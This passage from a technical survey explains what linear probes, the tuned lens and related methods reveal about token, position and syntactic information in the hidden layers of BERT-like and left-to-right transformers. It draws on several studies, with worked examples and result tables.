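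Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, separated these possibilities for the 24-layer BERT-large. They masked one word in each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and fitted a matrix $A_l$ for every layer that turns the hidden state at the masked position into an estimate of the final one:

$$A_l = \arg\min_A \sum \big\lVert A\,h^{(l)} - h^{(24)} \big\rVert^2$$

They then applied BERT's output layer to the estimate. For the sentence "aldridge had shoulder surgery in", followed by a masked word, the two methods gave these top guesses:

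| Layer | Output layer alone | With the fitted matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | fellowship, employment, agreement | time, it, her |
| 12 | cyclist, emergencies, seniors | 2009, 2008, 2010 |
| 24 | september, november, december | september, november, december |

By layer 12, the hidden state contains enough information to suggest a date, but the output layer alone doesn't reveal it. In the first ten layers, predictions made with the output layer alone almost never matched BERT's final guess. With the matrix, more than a quarter matched from layer 3 onwards. Yom Din and colleagues also judged by hand whether the top five words fitted the sentence grammatically. Across all layers, 85.4% fitted with the matrix and 52.8% without it.

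Some early matches probably reflect word frequency. At layer 0 the vectors at masked positions differ only by position, so the matrix can at best return roughly the average final vector. The output layer would turn this into a common word, which is sometimes also BERT's final prediction.

Direct readings may work better in BERT-base, which Aoyama and Schneider used, than in BERT-large. In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that BERT-base's output layer can identify most visible tokens from the model's intermediate layers, while BERT-large's is much less accurate, especially in early layers. Aoyama and Schneider, however, expected the two sizes to behave alike.

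The best-known correction is the tuned lens, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) presented in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. It also learns a matrix for each layer, plus a constant vector:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h^{(l)}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h^{(l)} + b_l)$$

The lens is trained to match the model's final probability distribution, whereas a token probe is trained to predict the true token. If the model predicts "car" where the true token is "garage", the lens learns to predict "car" as well. Learning facts about language that the model doesn't use in its predictions therefore doesn't help the lens match the model's output. The lens can still learn shortcuts, because a matrix fitted to the final output may do some of the computation that the remaining layers would do.

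The correction made a large difference in left-to-right models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the plain logit lens is so biased towards some words that its average distribution differs from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top word at more than half the layers is often the current input token. The tuned lens was much less biased, and its predictions were closer to the final ones at every depth. Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens mainly for transformers that rescale the vector before each step, but BERT rescales it afterwards, so these results may not fully apply to it.

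### Visible tokens under three training tasks

A text usually contains many more visible tokens than masked ones, and the same layers process both. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) examined how the training task affects what happens to tokens in these layers. They trained three models with the same architecture on the same English sentences, one to predict the next token, one to restore masked tokens, and one to translate into German. Each had six layers and vectors of 512 numbers. In the translation model, they studied only the part that reads the English sentence.

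They estimated how much the hidden states reveal about the input token as follows:

1. Collect the vectors of 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, separately for each layer.
2. Sort each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters, so that similar vectors end up together.
3. Replace each vector by the number of its cluster, and compute the mutual information between that number and the token.

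If every cluster contained only one kind of token, knowing the cluster would identify the token, but knowing it reveals less when the cluster mixes "is" and "was".

Information about the input token falls from layer to layer in the next-token model, but only slightly in the translation model. In the masked model, it falls at first, then rises again in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call these two phases context encoding and token reconstruction.

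The researchers warn that estimates of mutual information from limited samples are unreliable for vectors this long, so they also checked the result using nearest neighbours. For each of 100 common words, they took 1,000 occurrences of the word and 9,000 occurrences of words with similar embeddings, then counted how often a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. The curves looked much like those from the clusters. The results also held for different random initialisations, for English sentences from a French dataset, and for training sets of 2.5 million to 38 million sentences.

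The same nearest-neighbour method shows that context matters most around layer 2 in the masked model. Vectors with the same adjacent tokens become more similar up to that layer and less similar afterwards. Rare tokens also change more than frequent ones in the top layers, possibly because those layers are restoring the exact word.

For masked training, Voita and colleagues ran a separate test on tokens they had replaced at random, as when "my dog is hairy" becomes "my dog is apple". Here the input is "apple" and the target is "hairy". From the bottom to the top of the network, information about the input falls and information about the target rises. The target isn't visible at that position, so this rise must come from context.

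They also plotted the vectors for "is", "are", "was" and "were" in two dimensions, with 15% of tokens masked as in training. After the first layer, the masked positions form their own group. In later layers, this group splits up as its members move towards the individual words.

### How much to rely on a visible token

BERT's training rule explains why a model should check visible tokens against their context. Among the target positions that show an ordinary word, half show the genuine word and half a random one. Suppose that the context alone gives the visible word a probability of $p$, and that random replacements come evenly from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Since both cases are equally common, the probability that the visible word is genuine is

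$$P(\text{genuine}) = \frac{p}{p + 1/V}.$$

For BERT, $V$ is about 30,000. A visible word with a probability of 1% given the context is therefore genuine in 99.7% of cases, while one with a probability of one in a million is genuine in only 3%. The best strategy is to repeat a plausible word and replace an implausible one with whatever the context suggests. The model has to process the context before it can tell whether the word is plausible, so it makes sense that context comes first and the token later.

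By the same calculation, the model shouldn't discard the visible token. Many words could replace "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", so the model can't determine from context alone which one the text contains. It can repeat the right word reliably only if some hidden state has preserved it.

Voita and colleagues found experimental evidence for the effect of random replacements. They prevented all other positions from attending to one token at a given layer and measured how much the vectors at those positions changed. Rare tokens had an extreme influence at every layer of the next-token model and at the first layer of the translation model, but they weren't the most influential tokens in the lower layers of the masked model. When the researchers retrained the next-token and translation models with 10% of the input tokens replaced at random, the extreme influence disappeared.

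This makes it likely that unreliable input teaches a model to depend less on single tokens when it updates other positions. It doesn't directly explain why a token becomes less prominent at its own position. Training one architecture with and without random replacements, and repeating the cluster analysis on both versions, would test whether unreliable input causes that too. The version without replacements could use NeoBERT's rule, which always uses the mask token. The model would then never have to restore a visible token, so training would put little pressure on its top layers to make the token prominent again.

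### Why the middle-layer dip is compatible with accurate probes

The fall and return seem to conflict with results for BERT-base, where a trained linear map still picked the right input token at 93% of positions after the last layer. Kao and colleagues' results are even harder to reconcile with forgetting. They applied the output layer to every hidden state of unmasked film reviews and compared its top word with the input. In most of the models they tested, including BERT-base, accuracy was above 80% at most intermediate layers, even though the output layer had to choose from the entire vocabulary and had not been trained on those layers. For "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements", the top words at layer 6 were "it was was a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements".

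The way clustering works explains most of the conflict. Clustering groups vectors by their overall distance, so the components that vary most have the greatest effect. Suppose each vector is the sum of a token component and a context component, and the context component varies three times as much. The clusters will then mostly follow the context, but a linear probe can still recover the token perfectly by giving the context directions no weight. If a later layer enlarges the token component, the clusters will follow the token again, even though the vectors encoded it all along.

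This also weakens Voita and colleagues' inference that the information regained in the top layers must come from other positions. They reason that a vector can't gain information about its token by itself. That is true of the full mutual information, but the amount measured by clustering can also rise when a feed-forward step strengthens a component already in the vector.

The experiments show that, in a six-layer masked model, a visible token affects the overall arrangement of vectors less in the middle layers than at the top. The idea that the model forgets the token and then recreates it is an interpretation of this result. Linear probes on BERT-base don't show lemma information returning at the top. Running linear probes on Voita and colleagues' models would show how much of the dip in the middle layers is due to the method used to measure it.

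### The best possible prediction in a tiny language

Nobody knows the true probabilities for a masked word in natural text. If researchers generate the text from a grammar with fixed probabilities, they can calculate the true probabilities for each masked word and compare the model's predictions with them. The standard method for the calculation is the inside-outside algorithm.

Take a language in which every sentence has three words. The symbols $N_1$ and $V_1$ stand for a singular noun and verb, and $N_2$ and $V_2$ for plural ones:

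| Symbol | What it can become |
|---|---|
| Sentence | $NP_1\,V_1$ (50%), $NP_2\,V_2$ (50%) |
| $NP_1$ | "the" $N_1$ |
| $NP_2$ | "the" $N_2$ |
| $N_1$ | dog (75%), sheep (25%) |
| $N_2$ | dogs (50%), sheep (50%) |
| $V_1$ | sleeps (50%), slept (50%) |
| $V_2$ | sleep (50%), slept (50%) |

Suppose the middle word of "the dog sleeps" is masked. The algorithm first computes inside probabilities, working upwards from the words. The inside probability $\alpha(A,i,j)$ is the probability that symbol $A$ produces the words from position $i$ to position $j$. For "sleeps", it is 0.5 under $V_1$ and 0 under $V_2$. The masked position could hold any noun, so $N_1$ and $N_2$ both have an inside probability of 1 there, and so do $NP_1$ and $NP_2$ for the noun phrase.

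The algorithm then works downwards. The outside probability $\beta(A,i,j)$ is the probability of everything outside that stretch, given that $A$ fills it. For $NP_1$ it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the probability of the singular sentence rule times that of "sleeps" under $V_1$. For $NP_2$ it is 0.5 × 0 = 0. The two nouns inherit these values. The probability of each candidate word $w$ at the masked position is then

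$$P(w) \propto \sum_A \beta(A,i,i)\,\Pr[A \to w],$$

which gives 75% for "dog" and 25% for "sheep". If the last word is "slept", the noun could be singular or plural. Both nouns then have an outside probability of 0.25, and the prediction is 37.5% "dog", 37.5% "sheep" and 25% "dogs".

Longer sentences can often be divided into phrases in many ways. The upward pass covers all of them by adding up the possible split points $s$:

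$$\alpha(A,i,j) = \sum_{B,C}\sum_{s=i}^{j-1} \Pr[A \to B\,C]\;\alpha(B,i,s)\;\alpha(C,s+1,j)$$

Because it stores the result for every shorter stretch, it never has to list all the trees.

### Do masked encoders run this algorithm?

*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi et al., 2023) proves that no method achieves a lower masked-prediction loss than the inside-outside algorithm on text from such a grammar. Any method that produces the same probabilities would achieve the same loss, so the proof doesn't show which method a trained model uses.

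They also show that a transformer can carry out the algorithm, but only a very large one. For a grammar drawn from English newspaper text, with 1,600 symbols and an average of 25 words per sentence, their construction needs about 50 layers, 1,600 attention heads per layer and vectors of 80,000 numbers. BERT-base has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers. Keeping only the most common symbols and compressing their probabilities reduces the requirement to 15 heads per layer and vectors of about 1,300 numbers. The F1 score of the resulting parse trees, which combines the share of correct phrases found with the share of proposed phrases that are correct, falls from 78.8% to 71.3%. Even this version needs about 50 layers, so it isn't a realistic account of BERT.

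To see what models learn in practice, Zhao and colleagues trained encoders of RoBERTa's design on text generated from the English grammar. Phrases in this text have the structure of English but no sensible meaning, so a model can't use meaning to find the structure. The researchers then trained linear probes on newspaper sentences to recover parse trees. Another set predicted the algorithm's probability that a given stretch of words forms a phrase, using the last-layer vectors at its first and last words:

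| Layers | Perplexity | Parse trees (F1) | Correlation, 2-word stretches | Correlation, 10-word stretches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110.6 | 63.0% | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 105.8 | 68.2% | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| 12 | 106.7 | 69.3% | 0.88 | 0.51 |

Lower perplexity means better predictions of masked words. The parse-tree probes scored below 41% at layer 0, so the later layers add information about structure. At every layer except layer 0, the probes did much better on the real task than on a control task with arbitrary labels.

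Zhao and colleagues conclude that masked training may encourage a model to approximate the inside-outside algorithm. The results from the one-layer model are a reason to doubt this. One layer is too few to carry out a step-by-step recursion over ten words, yet the output of a linear probe on this model correlates with the algorithm's probabilities almost as well as that of a probe on the twelve-layer model.

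Local cues at the edges of a stretch could explain most of that correlation. A small nonlinear probe separates the two models better on ten-word stretches, with 0.68 for the one-layer model and 0.77 for the twelve-layer model, so the deeper model probably computes something more.

### Learning a tree level by level

*How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence from a simpler language. Each sequence has 16 symbols from an alphabet of four. A starting symbol produces two symbols, each of those produces two more, and so on for four rounds. The tree always has the same shape, so the model has to infer only the hidden symbols. On such trees, inside-outside reduces to belief propagation, a simpler algorithm that gives the exact probabilities for a masked symbol.

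The researchers trained a four-layer encoder to restore one masked symbol per sequence. Its predicted probabilities closely matched the exact ones, although its training targets were only the correct symbols, not the probabilities. The match was looser but still clear on sequences of symbols drawn uniformly at random, which differ greatly from the training data. A model that had learned only to pick the most likely symbol would not be expected to match the whole distribution.

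They also built versions of the algorithm that use only dependencies within short blocks. Early in training, the encoder's predictions matched these versions best. As training continued, its predictions came to match versions that cover longer blocks, one level of the tree at a time.

To find out where the computation happens, Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained small nonlinear probes to predict a symbol's ancestors in the tree from that symbol's vector alone. The probes could identify the parent after the first layer, the grandparent as well after the second, and so on, though accuracy dropped for ancestors further up. The probes for different layers had the same design and the same amount of training data, so their own learning can't explain this order.

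Belief propagation normally goes up the tree and back down, which would take eight steps here. The researchers constructed a four-layer transformer that does both passes at once by storing extra intermediate results in each vector. This shows that four layers are enough, but not that the trained encoder uses the same construction.

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside–Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, November 2026) studied a language in which the shape of the tree varies, as it does in English. It used left-to-right models that predict only the last token of a sentence, so its results apply to masked encoders only by analogy.

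Parley's models learn in stages, and the loss at each stage matches a value calculated from the grammar. At first, they use only the last two visible tokens. The missing token might form a group of three with both of them or a pair with only the last one. This ambiguity makes the loss about 1.21 instead of 0.69. The models resolve it once they can identify the preceding group, and in later stages they also use more distant parts of the sentence.

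When all trees had the same shape, linear probes showed one level of the grammar becoming usable per layer, much as in Garnier-Brun and colleagues' encoder. When tree shapes varied, the most abstract hidden symbol became linearly decodable around the middle of the 6- and 12-layer models, and the second half of the network gradually improved the prediction. Three-layer models never reached the best possible loss, even after long training.

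This division resembles the two phases that Voita and colleagues describe, in which the encoder first encodes context and later forms the prediction. It is still unknown whether masked encoders divide the work this way when trees vary. Zhao and colleagues trained encoders on varying trees, but they probed the phrase probabilities only at layer 0 and the last layer.

### Losing position in the last layer

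The last layer also affects information other than tokens. Lequeu and colleagues trained several six-layer versions of NeoBERT, one of which adds a learned position vector to each token embedding, as BERT does. Linear probes then estimated each token's position in a text of 512 tokens. The score, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for always guessing the average:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
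|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Position is easy to read until the second-to-last layer and then mostly disappears. The paper's text gives a score of 0.34 for the last layer. Two versions that use position only inside attention did not score above 0.50 at any layer.

Lequeu and colleagues suspected that masked prediction makes position harder to read in the last layer. The output layer uses the entire last hidden state to score words, and a word's position in a long text helps little in predicting the word. They tested this with a model that keeps position in a block of 48 numbers, separate from the 720 numbers for everything else. In one version the output layer used only the 720 numbers, and in the other it used all 768. The two versions gave similar results up to the second-to-last layer. In the last layer, position became much harder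 to read from the 48 numbers only when the output layer used them.

This is good evidence that the output layer contributes to the loss of position information, but the comparison is a little uneven. When the output layer ignores the separate block, the final feed-forward step that writes to that block gets no training signal. Position information may survive there just because nothing trains that step to remove it.

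Voita and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Information about a token's position fades in the upper layers of the two models that predict tokens directly from their last layer, but remains detectable in the translation model, which passes its last layer to a decoder.

The loss of position could also affect token probes whose target includes position, such as the linear map for BERT-base. If BERT's last layer also discards position, some of that map's errors may be about a token's position, even though the hidden state still identifies the word.

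## How one vector can hold several tokens

Several tokens can share one vector because each layer adds to the vector it receives. A linear probe can separate the parts of the sum if they point in sufficiently different directions, even though the design of BERT-base doesn't reserve any of a hidden state's 768 numbers for the previous token.

### Adding the previous token

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that an attention layer sums the outputs of its parallel computations, called heads. Each head multiplies its weighted average of values by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the result to the existing vector. If $W_V$ is the matrix that computes the values, the product $M = W_O W_V$ determines what the head copies and where in the vector the copy ends up.

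Suppose that a head in the first layer gives all its attention to the previous position. Leaving out BERT's rescaling for now, the new vector is

$$h_i = x_i + M x_{i-1} + c_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the input vector at position $i$ and $c_i$ is everything that the other heads and the feed-forward step add. The vector now contains one image of the current token, $x_i$, and one of the previous token, $M x_{i-1}$. The second image stays there unless a later step removes it.

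A head in BERT-base uses 64-dimensional value vectors, so $M$ has rank at most 64. The previous token's image therefore lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions within the 768-dimensional space. If the current token's image lies mostly outside that subspace, a probe can recover both tokens. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings in large models are concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves room for information from other positions.

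### An example in four dimensions

Imagine a language with four words and a model whose hidden states have four numbers. The embeddings use only the first two:

| Word | Embedding |
|---|---|
| old | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| big | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| dog | (−1, 0, 0, 0) |
| cat | (0, −1, 0, 0) |

Let $M$ copy the first two numbers of the previous word into the last two places. In "old dog", the hidden state at "dog" is then

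$$h = (-1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (-1, 0, 1, 0).$$

A probe for the current word can use the four embeddings as the rows of its matrix. Its scores for "old", "big", "dog" and "cat" are −1, 0, 1 and 0, so it predicts "dog". A probe for the previous word does the same with the last two numbers and predicts "old".

The images can also overlap. Suppose that $M$ writes 0.6 times the previous word's numbers into the first two places and 0.8 times those numbers into the last two. The hidden state at "dog" becomes (−0.4, 0, 0.8, 0). The first probe still picks "dog", but "dog" now leads the runner-up by 0.4 instead of 1. A trained probe can remove the previous word's contribution by subtracting 0.75 times the last two numbers from the first two, which gives back exactly (−1, 0). Overlap alone therefore causes no errors unless the two images coincide.

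It does cause errors when the vector also contains other material, because the subtraction brings some of that material into the result. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each of the four numbers, and let all 16 word pairs be equally common. The best linear probes then have roughly these error rates, for the current and the previous word alike:

| Cosine between a word's two images | Errors |
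|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.60 | 5% |
| 0.87 | 15% |
| 0.96 | 27% |
| 1 | 44% |

Guessing would be wrong 75% of the time. In the last row, the hidden state is just the sum of the two embeddings, so "old dog" and "dog old" give the same vector and no probe can recover the order. The probe still gets more than half the answers right because some sums narrow down the possibilities. For example, only "dog dog" gives a sum of (−2, 0).

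### Room for many neighbours

The images of different offsets don't have to be exactly perpendicular, and a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of BERT-base, typically have a cosine of about 0.04. If every offset needed a separate 64-dimensional block, BERT-base would have room for only twelve offsets.

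A rough calculation shows how many tokens could fit. Let a hidden state be the sum of $n$ token images, each of length 1 and with a random direction. A probe scores every candidate at one offset by the dot product of its image with the hidden state. The right candidate scores about 1. The wrong ones get random scores with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n/768}$, and the highest of about 30,500 such scores is typically 4.1 standard deviations above zero. The right candidate usually wins if

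$$4.1\sqrt{\frac{n}{768}} < 1, \quad\text{or}\quad n < 46.$$

With ten tokens, the best wrong candidate scores only about 0.47, so the probe almost never fails. Vocabulary size matters surprisingly little. Quadrupling it would lower the limit from 46 to about 40.

Tokens are harder to recover from real hidden states. The images of "dog" and "dogs" are probably much closer to each other than two random directions would be. The images of neighbouring tokens may also be much shorter than the image of the position's own token. If nine neighbours have images a tenth as long, the right neighbour scores 0.1, while the best wrong candidate scores about 0.15. The probe would then usually miss the neighbours but almost always find the position's own token. Brunner and colleagues observed broadly this pattern in BERT.

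In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this crowding in small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. The networks kept only as many features as they had dimensions when many features were active at once, but stored more, with some interference, when features were rarely active. At first the networks placed features in opposite pairs, like "old" and "dog" in the example above. This worked only in networks with a nonlinear output step that could filter out small amounts of interference.

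Tokens suit this kind of storage because each position holds only one of the 30,522 vocabulary entries. A probe's task is also easier than that of these networks because it only has to give the right token the highest score. Interference too weak to change which token ranks first does not affect the result.

Some evidence suggests that trained models keep different kinds of information in separate directions. The speech encoders that Choi and colleagues studied use orthogonal subspaces for sounds at different positions. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports orthogonal subspaces in transformers trained on sequences with several independent hidden factors, but the heads in those transformers don't necessarily specialize by factor. By analogy, if a probe can read the previous token from a vector, that doesn't show that one particular head copied it there.

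### Fillers and roles

The matrix $M$ in the example marks a word as the previous one by moving it to another part of the vector. A tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, generalises this idea. It describes a structure as a set of fillers, such as words, each paired with a role, such as "previous word" or "subject". Every filler has a vector $f$ and every role a vector $r$. For each pair, the matrix $f r^\top$ contains each number in $f$ multiplied by each number in $r$, and the representation is the sum of these matrices.

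The four-dimensional example already has this form. Let "old" be (1, 0) and "dog" (−1, 0), and let the roles be $r_0 = (1, 0)$ for the current word and $r_{-1} = (0, 1)$ for the previous one. For "old dog", the sum is

$$f_{\text{dog}}\,r_0^\top + f_{\text{old}}\,r_{-1}^\top = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Reading this matrix column by column gives (−1, 0, 1, 0), the same hidden state as before. Changing $r_{-1}$ to (0.6, 0.8) gives the version with overlap.

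Multiplying the matrix by an unbinding vector $u$ recovers the filler for one role if $u$ has a dot product of 1 with that role's vector and 0 with all the others. Such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent. For the overlapping role vectors, they are $u_0 = (1, -0.75)$ and $u_{-1} = (0, 1.25)$. Multiplying by $u_0$ performs the same subtraction that the trained probe had to learn.

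McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that ordinary networks arrive at such representations without anyone designing them to. Because a network can stretch and rotate its vectors freely, they test for the more general form

$$h \approx W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_k f_k r_k^\top\Big) + b,$$

where vec writes the matrix as a single list of numbers. They fitted this formula to vectors from seven large left-to-right models, including Gemma-3-27b and Llama-3.1-8b. When they replaced the models' own vectors with the approximations, the models behaved much as before. They could also edit a vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

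### Building a probe without training it

If the formula holds, it already contains a linear probe for every role. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, from August 2026, builds such probes in three steps:

1. Subtract $b$ from the hidden state and undo $W$ as well as possible, which gives an estimate of the matrix.
2. Multiply this matrix by the unbinding vector for the role, which gives an estimate of the filler.
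3. Compare this estimate with every filler vector and choose the best match.

Every step except the final choice is linear, so the linear steps together amount to a single matrix and a constant, like an ordinary probe. The formula is trained only to reproduce hidden states, and once fitted, it provides the probes for all roles.

The researchers tested this on three kinds of small recurrent network (a simple RNN, a GRU and an LSTM) that copy or reverse six numbers. They also used three models that turn a sentence into one vector. One was a version of ModernBERT, the others EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The sentences had the form "the carpenter will see the magician", with 77 possible nouns and five verbs. These are some of the accuracies:

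| Model | Target | Trained probe | Constructed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | subject | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| ModernBERT | verb | 100% | 98.0% |
| ModernBERT | object | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma | subject | 99.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | object | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| RNN, reversing | first number | 100% | 98.7% |
| GRU, reversing | first number | 58.7% | 57.3% |
| LSTM, reversing | first number | 65.9% | 75.6% |

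The constructed probes mostly come close to the trained ones and tend to do badly where the trained ones do. The paper reports similar agreement for three left-to-right models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, using the last-layer vector at the full stop. In these sentences the object is always one word before the full stop, the verb three and the subject five, so the probes are at word offsets −1, −3 and −5. Because these offsets never vary, the test can't distinguish the role "subject" from the role "five words back".

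The good match is also weaker evidence for fillers and roles than it seems. The filler vectors had at least 128 numbers each for only 82 words, so the formula could give every combination of word and role its own unrelated direction. The match therefore shows that the hidden state is close to a sum with one part per word, but not that "doctor" as subject and "doctor" as object have anything in common.

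A separate experiment tested whether the formula works for new combinations of number and position. The researchers left one combination out of the training data for each of the six positions, then fitted the formula and applied it to sequences with those combinations. They passed the resulting vectors to the second half of each network, which produces the output. The output was right for 100% of sequences with the RNNs, about 95% with the LSTMs, and 82% (copying) and 91% (reversing) with the GRUs. The formula could predict an unseen combination only if the networks represent a number similarly in different positions. For sentences, the formula explained 95% of the variation in vectors with new combinations of noun and role, compared with 97% for familiar ones.

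Undoing $W$ is the least understood step. For the recurrent networks, the matrix of products has 4,096 numbers and the hidden state of an RNN or GRU has only 256, so in general the matrix cannot be recovered from the hidden state. A regularised inverse works anyway, and the researchers say they have no principled explanation. A likely reason is that only a few combinations of number and position occur, so the matrices fill a small part of the space of possible matrices.

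### Where the sum breaks down

BERT's rescaling makes it harder to recover tokens exactly. After each step, the model subtracts the average of the vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. In the four-dimensional example, "dog dog" gives (−1, 0, −1, 0) and "big big" gives (0, 1, 0, 1). After rescaling, both become (−1, 1, −1, 1), so no probe can tell them apart. Such collisions should be rare in BERT, where subtracting the average removes only one direction out of 768. The division affects every direction equally, but it shrinks an old token's image as later layers add to the vector.

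The feed-forward step can add components that don't belong to any single token. For example, a unit might respond only when "York" follows "New", so its output depends on the pair. Later steps can also erase information. Elhage and colleagues found hints of this in units whose output points almost opposite to the direction they read, and in heads that mostly attend to their own position and write back roughly the negative of what is there. If a head had added $M x_{i-1}$, a later step that added $-M x_{i-1}$ would make the previous token unreadable.

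Attention also doesn't have to follow fixed offsets. A head that attends to the most recent verb would add information about that verb to the vector whether the verb is one word back or six, so a probe for any single offset would usually miss it.

In the GRUs and LSTMs, some of the information may not be stored linearly. Both networks reverse sequences perfectly, so they must retain the first number, yet linear probes often fail to recover it. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* attributes this to storage that linear probes can't fully read, but insufficient training of the probes explains at least part of it. For the LSTM, the constructed probe beat the trained one by almost ten points although both are linear, so the trained probe can't have been the best linear probe. The researchers had trained it for only five passes over the data.

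A few very large numbers can dominate a vector. For example, (−1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −1, 0) point in different directions, with a cosine of −0.5. If both get a fifth number equal to 50, their cosine rises to 0.999. Methods that compare whole vectors, such as nearest-neighbour search, would then barely distinguish them. A linear probe can still learn to ignore the large number, but training may take longer unless the researcher first rescales all the numbers to a similar range.

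### Directions that serve the mask token

The calculation for many neighbours assumed that ordinary tokens can use all 768 dimensions. *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling* (Meng, Krishnan and colleagues, 2023) argues that masked training reserves some of those dimensions for mask tokens, which don't occur in ordinary text.

Meng and colleagues argue that at some layer, the vectors at masked positions must use directions that ordinary tokens don't. These vectors differ only by position at the input, so together they span few dimensions, but by the output they need many dimensions to produce very different predictions for different contexts. The paper shows that if the vectors at masked positions never left the space that ordinary tokens span, repeated attention would make all the vectors more and more alike until they spanned a single dimension, and the model could no longer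 make varied predictions.

The proof leaves out the feed-forward steps and, more importantly, the addition of each step's output to the existing vector. This addition keeps vectors from collapsing, so the contradiction the proof relies on may not arise in a real encoder. The case for the claim therefore depends on experiments.

Meng and colleagues ran RoBERTa-base on about 5 million tokens, once with 15% of them masked and once with none. For each layer, they calculated how many directions are needed to account for 90% of the vectors' total squared length:

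$$\mathrm{rank}_{0.9}(H) = \min\Big\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i}\sigma_i^2} \ge 0.9\Big\}$$

Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the amount along the $i$-th strongest direction. In almost every layer, the effective rank was lower for the text without masks, and the gap grew with depth. The effective rank of the vectors at masked positions alone rose through the network.

This fits the argument, but it doesn't show that ordinary tokens leave the extra directions empty. Those directions could still hold part of the remaining 10%, and a probe can read a token from directions with little variation. Masking also damages the context of the visible tokens, which may change their vectors. Comparing only the visible tokens from the two runs would separate this effect from the contribution of the mask tokens.

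As a fix, Meng and colleagues propose MAE-LM, which leaves masked positions out of the encoder's input altogether. A small second network of four layers receives the encoder's output, puts mask tokens back in the gaps, and predicts the missing words. After training, only the encoder remains in use. These are the results for encoders trained on the same text:

| Training method | Average on GLUE | Exact answers on SQuAD 2.0 |
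|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, retrained by Meng and colleagues | 85.2 | 78.3 |
| MAE-LM | 86.1 | 81.1 |

GLUE is a collection of language understanding tasks, and SQuAD 2.0 tests question answering. MAE-LM also closed the gap in effective rank, and its effective rank stayed higher than RoBERTa's after further training on one of the GLUE tasks.

One version added the second network but kept mask tokens in the encoder. It scored 85.1 on GLUE, so the extra layers don't explain the gain. In another version, the encoder still received mask tokens, but the second network discarded the encoder's output at those positions and started from the plain mask embedding. This scored 85.9, almost as high as leaving mask tokens out of the encoder. Their presence alone therefore seems to do little harm. The harm comes mainly when training makes the encoder itself build up predictions at their positions, as the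 argument implies.

Another measure of dimension is nearly the same at masked and ordinary positions. *Less is More* (2025) estimates the local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which a vector's nearest neighbours spread out. The estimate compares the distances to a vector's nearest and second-nearest neighbours within groups of 128 vectors drawn from a sample of 60,000. In the last layer of RoBERTa-base, on a set of dialogues, the median was about 7 for both ordinary and masked tokens.

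The two results are compatible because a set of points can have a low local dimension and still extend in many directions overall. A long, winding curve, for example, has a local dimension of 1 but can extend into all 768 dimensions. The vectors at masked and ordinary positions could therefore have equally low local dimensions but lie in partly different directions. The value of 7 also depends on the sample and the group size, and *Less is More* recommends using such estimates for comparisons, not as absolute values.

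Neither paper measures how well a probe can recover tokens. If masked training leaves ordinary tokens with fewer directions, their images should interfere more, and neighbouring tokens should be harder to recover than in an encoder like MAE-LM. Training the same offset probes on MAE-LM and on the matching RoBERTa would test this.

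## Past and future tokens in left-to-right models

In a left-to-right model, the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. A probe at a negative offset therefore tests how well the vector preserves earlier tokens, and a probe at a positive offset tests how well the vector predicts later ones.

The best possible score is also higher for the previous token than for the next one. The previous token is in the input, so a probe could in principle recover it every time. Many words could follow "my dog is", so even a perfect model would often fail to predict "hairy".

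Feucht and colleagues used their probes for offsets −3 to 1 to test for both past and future tokens in Llama-2-7b. On ordinary text, accuracy for the current and previous tokens declines gradually through the layers, while accuracy for the next token rises. Voita and colleagues' small next-token model lost information about its input tokens in much the same way. But at some positions in Llama-2-7b, the decline is sudden.

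### Token erasure at the end of words and names

Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has a related meaning. Feucht and colleagues asked how the model turns such pieces into a usable representation of the whole. They expected that the vector at the last piece might store the earlier ones. For example, the vector at "Wars" in "Star Wars" would also encode "Star".

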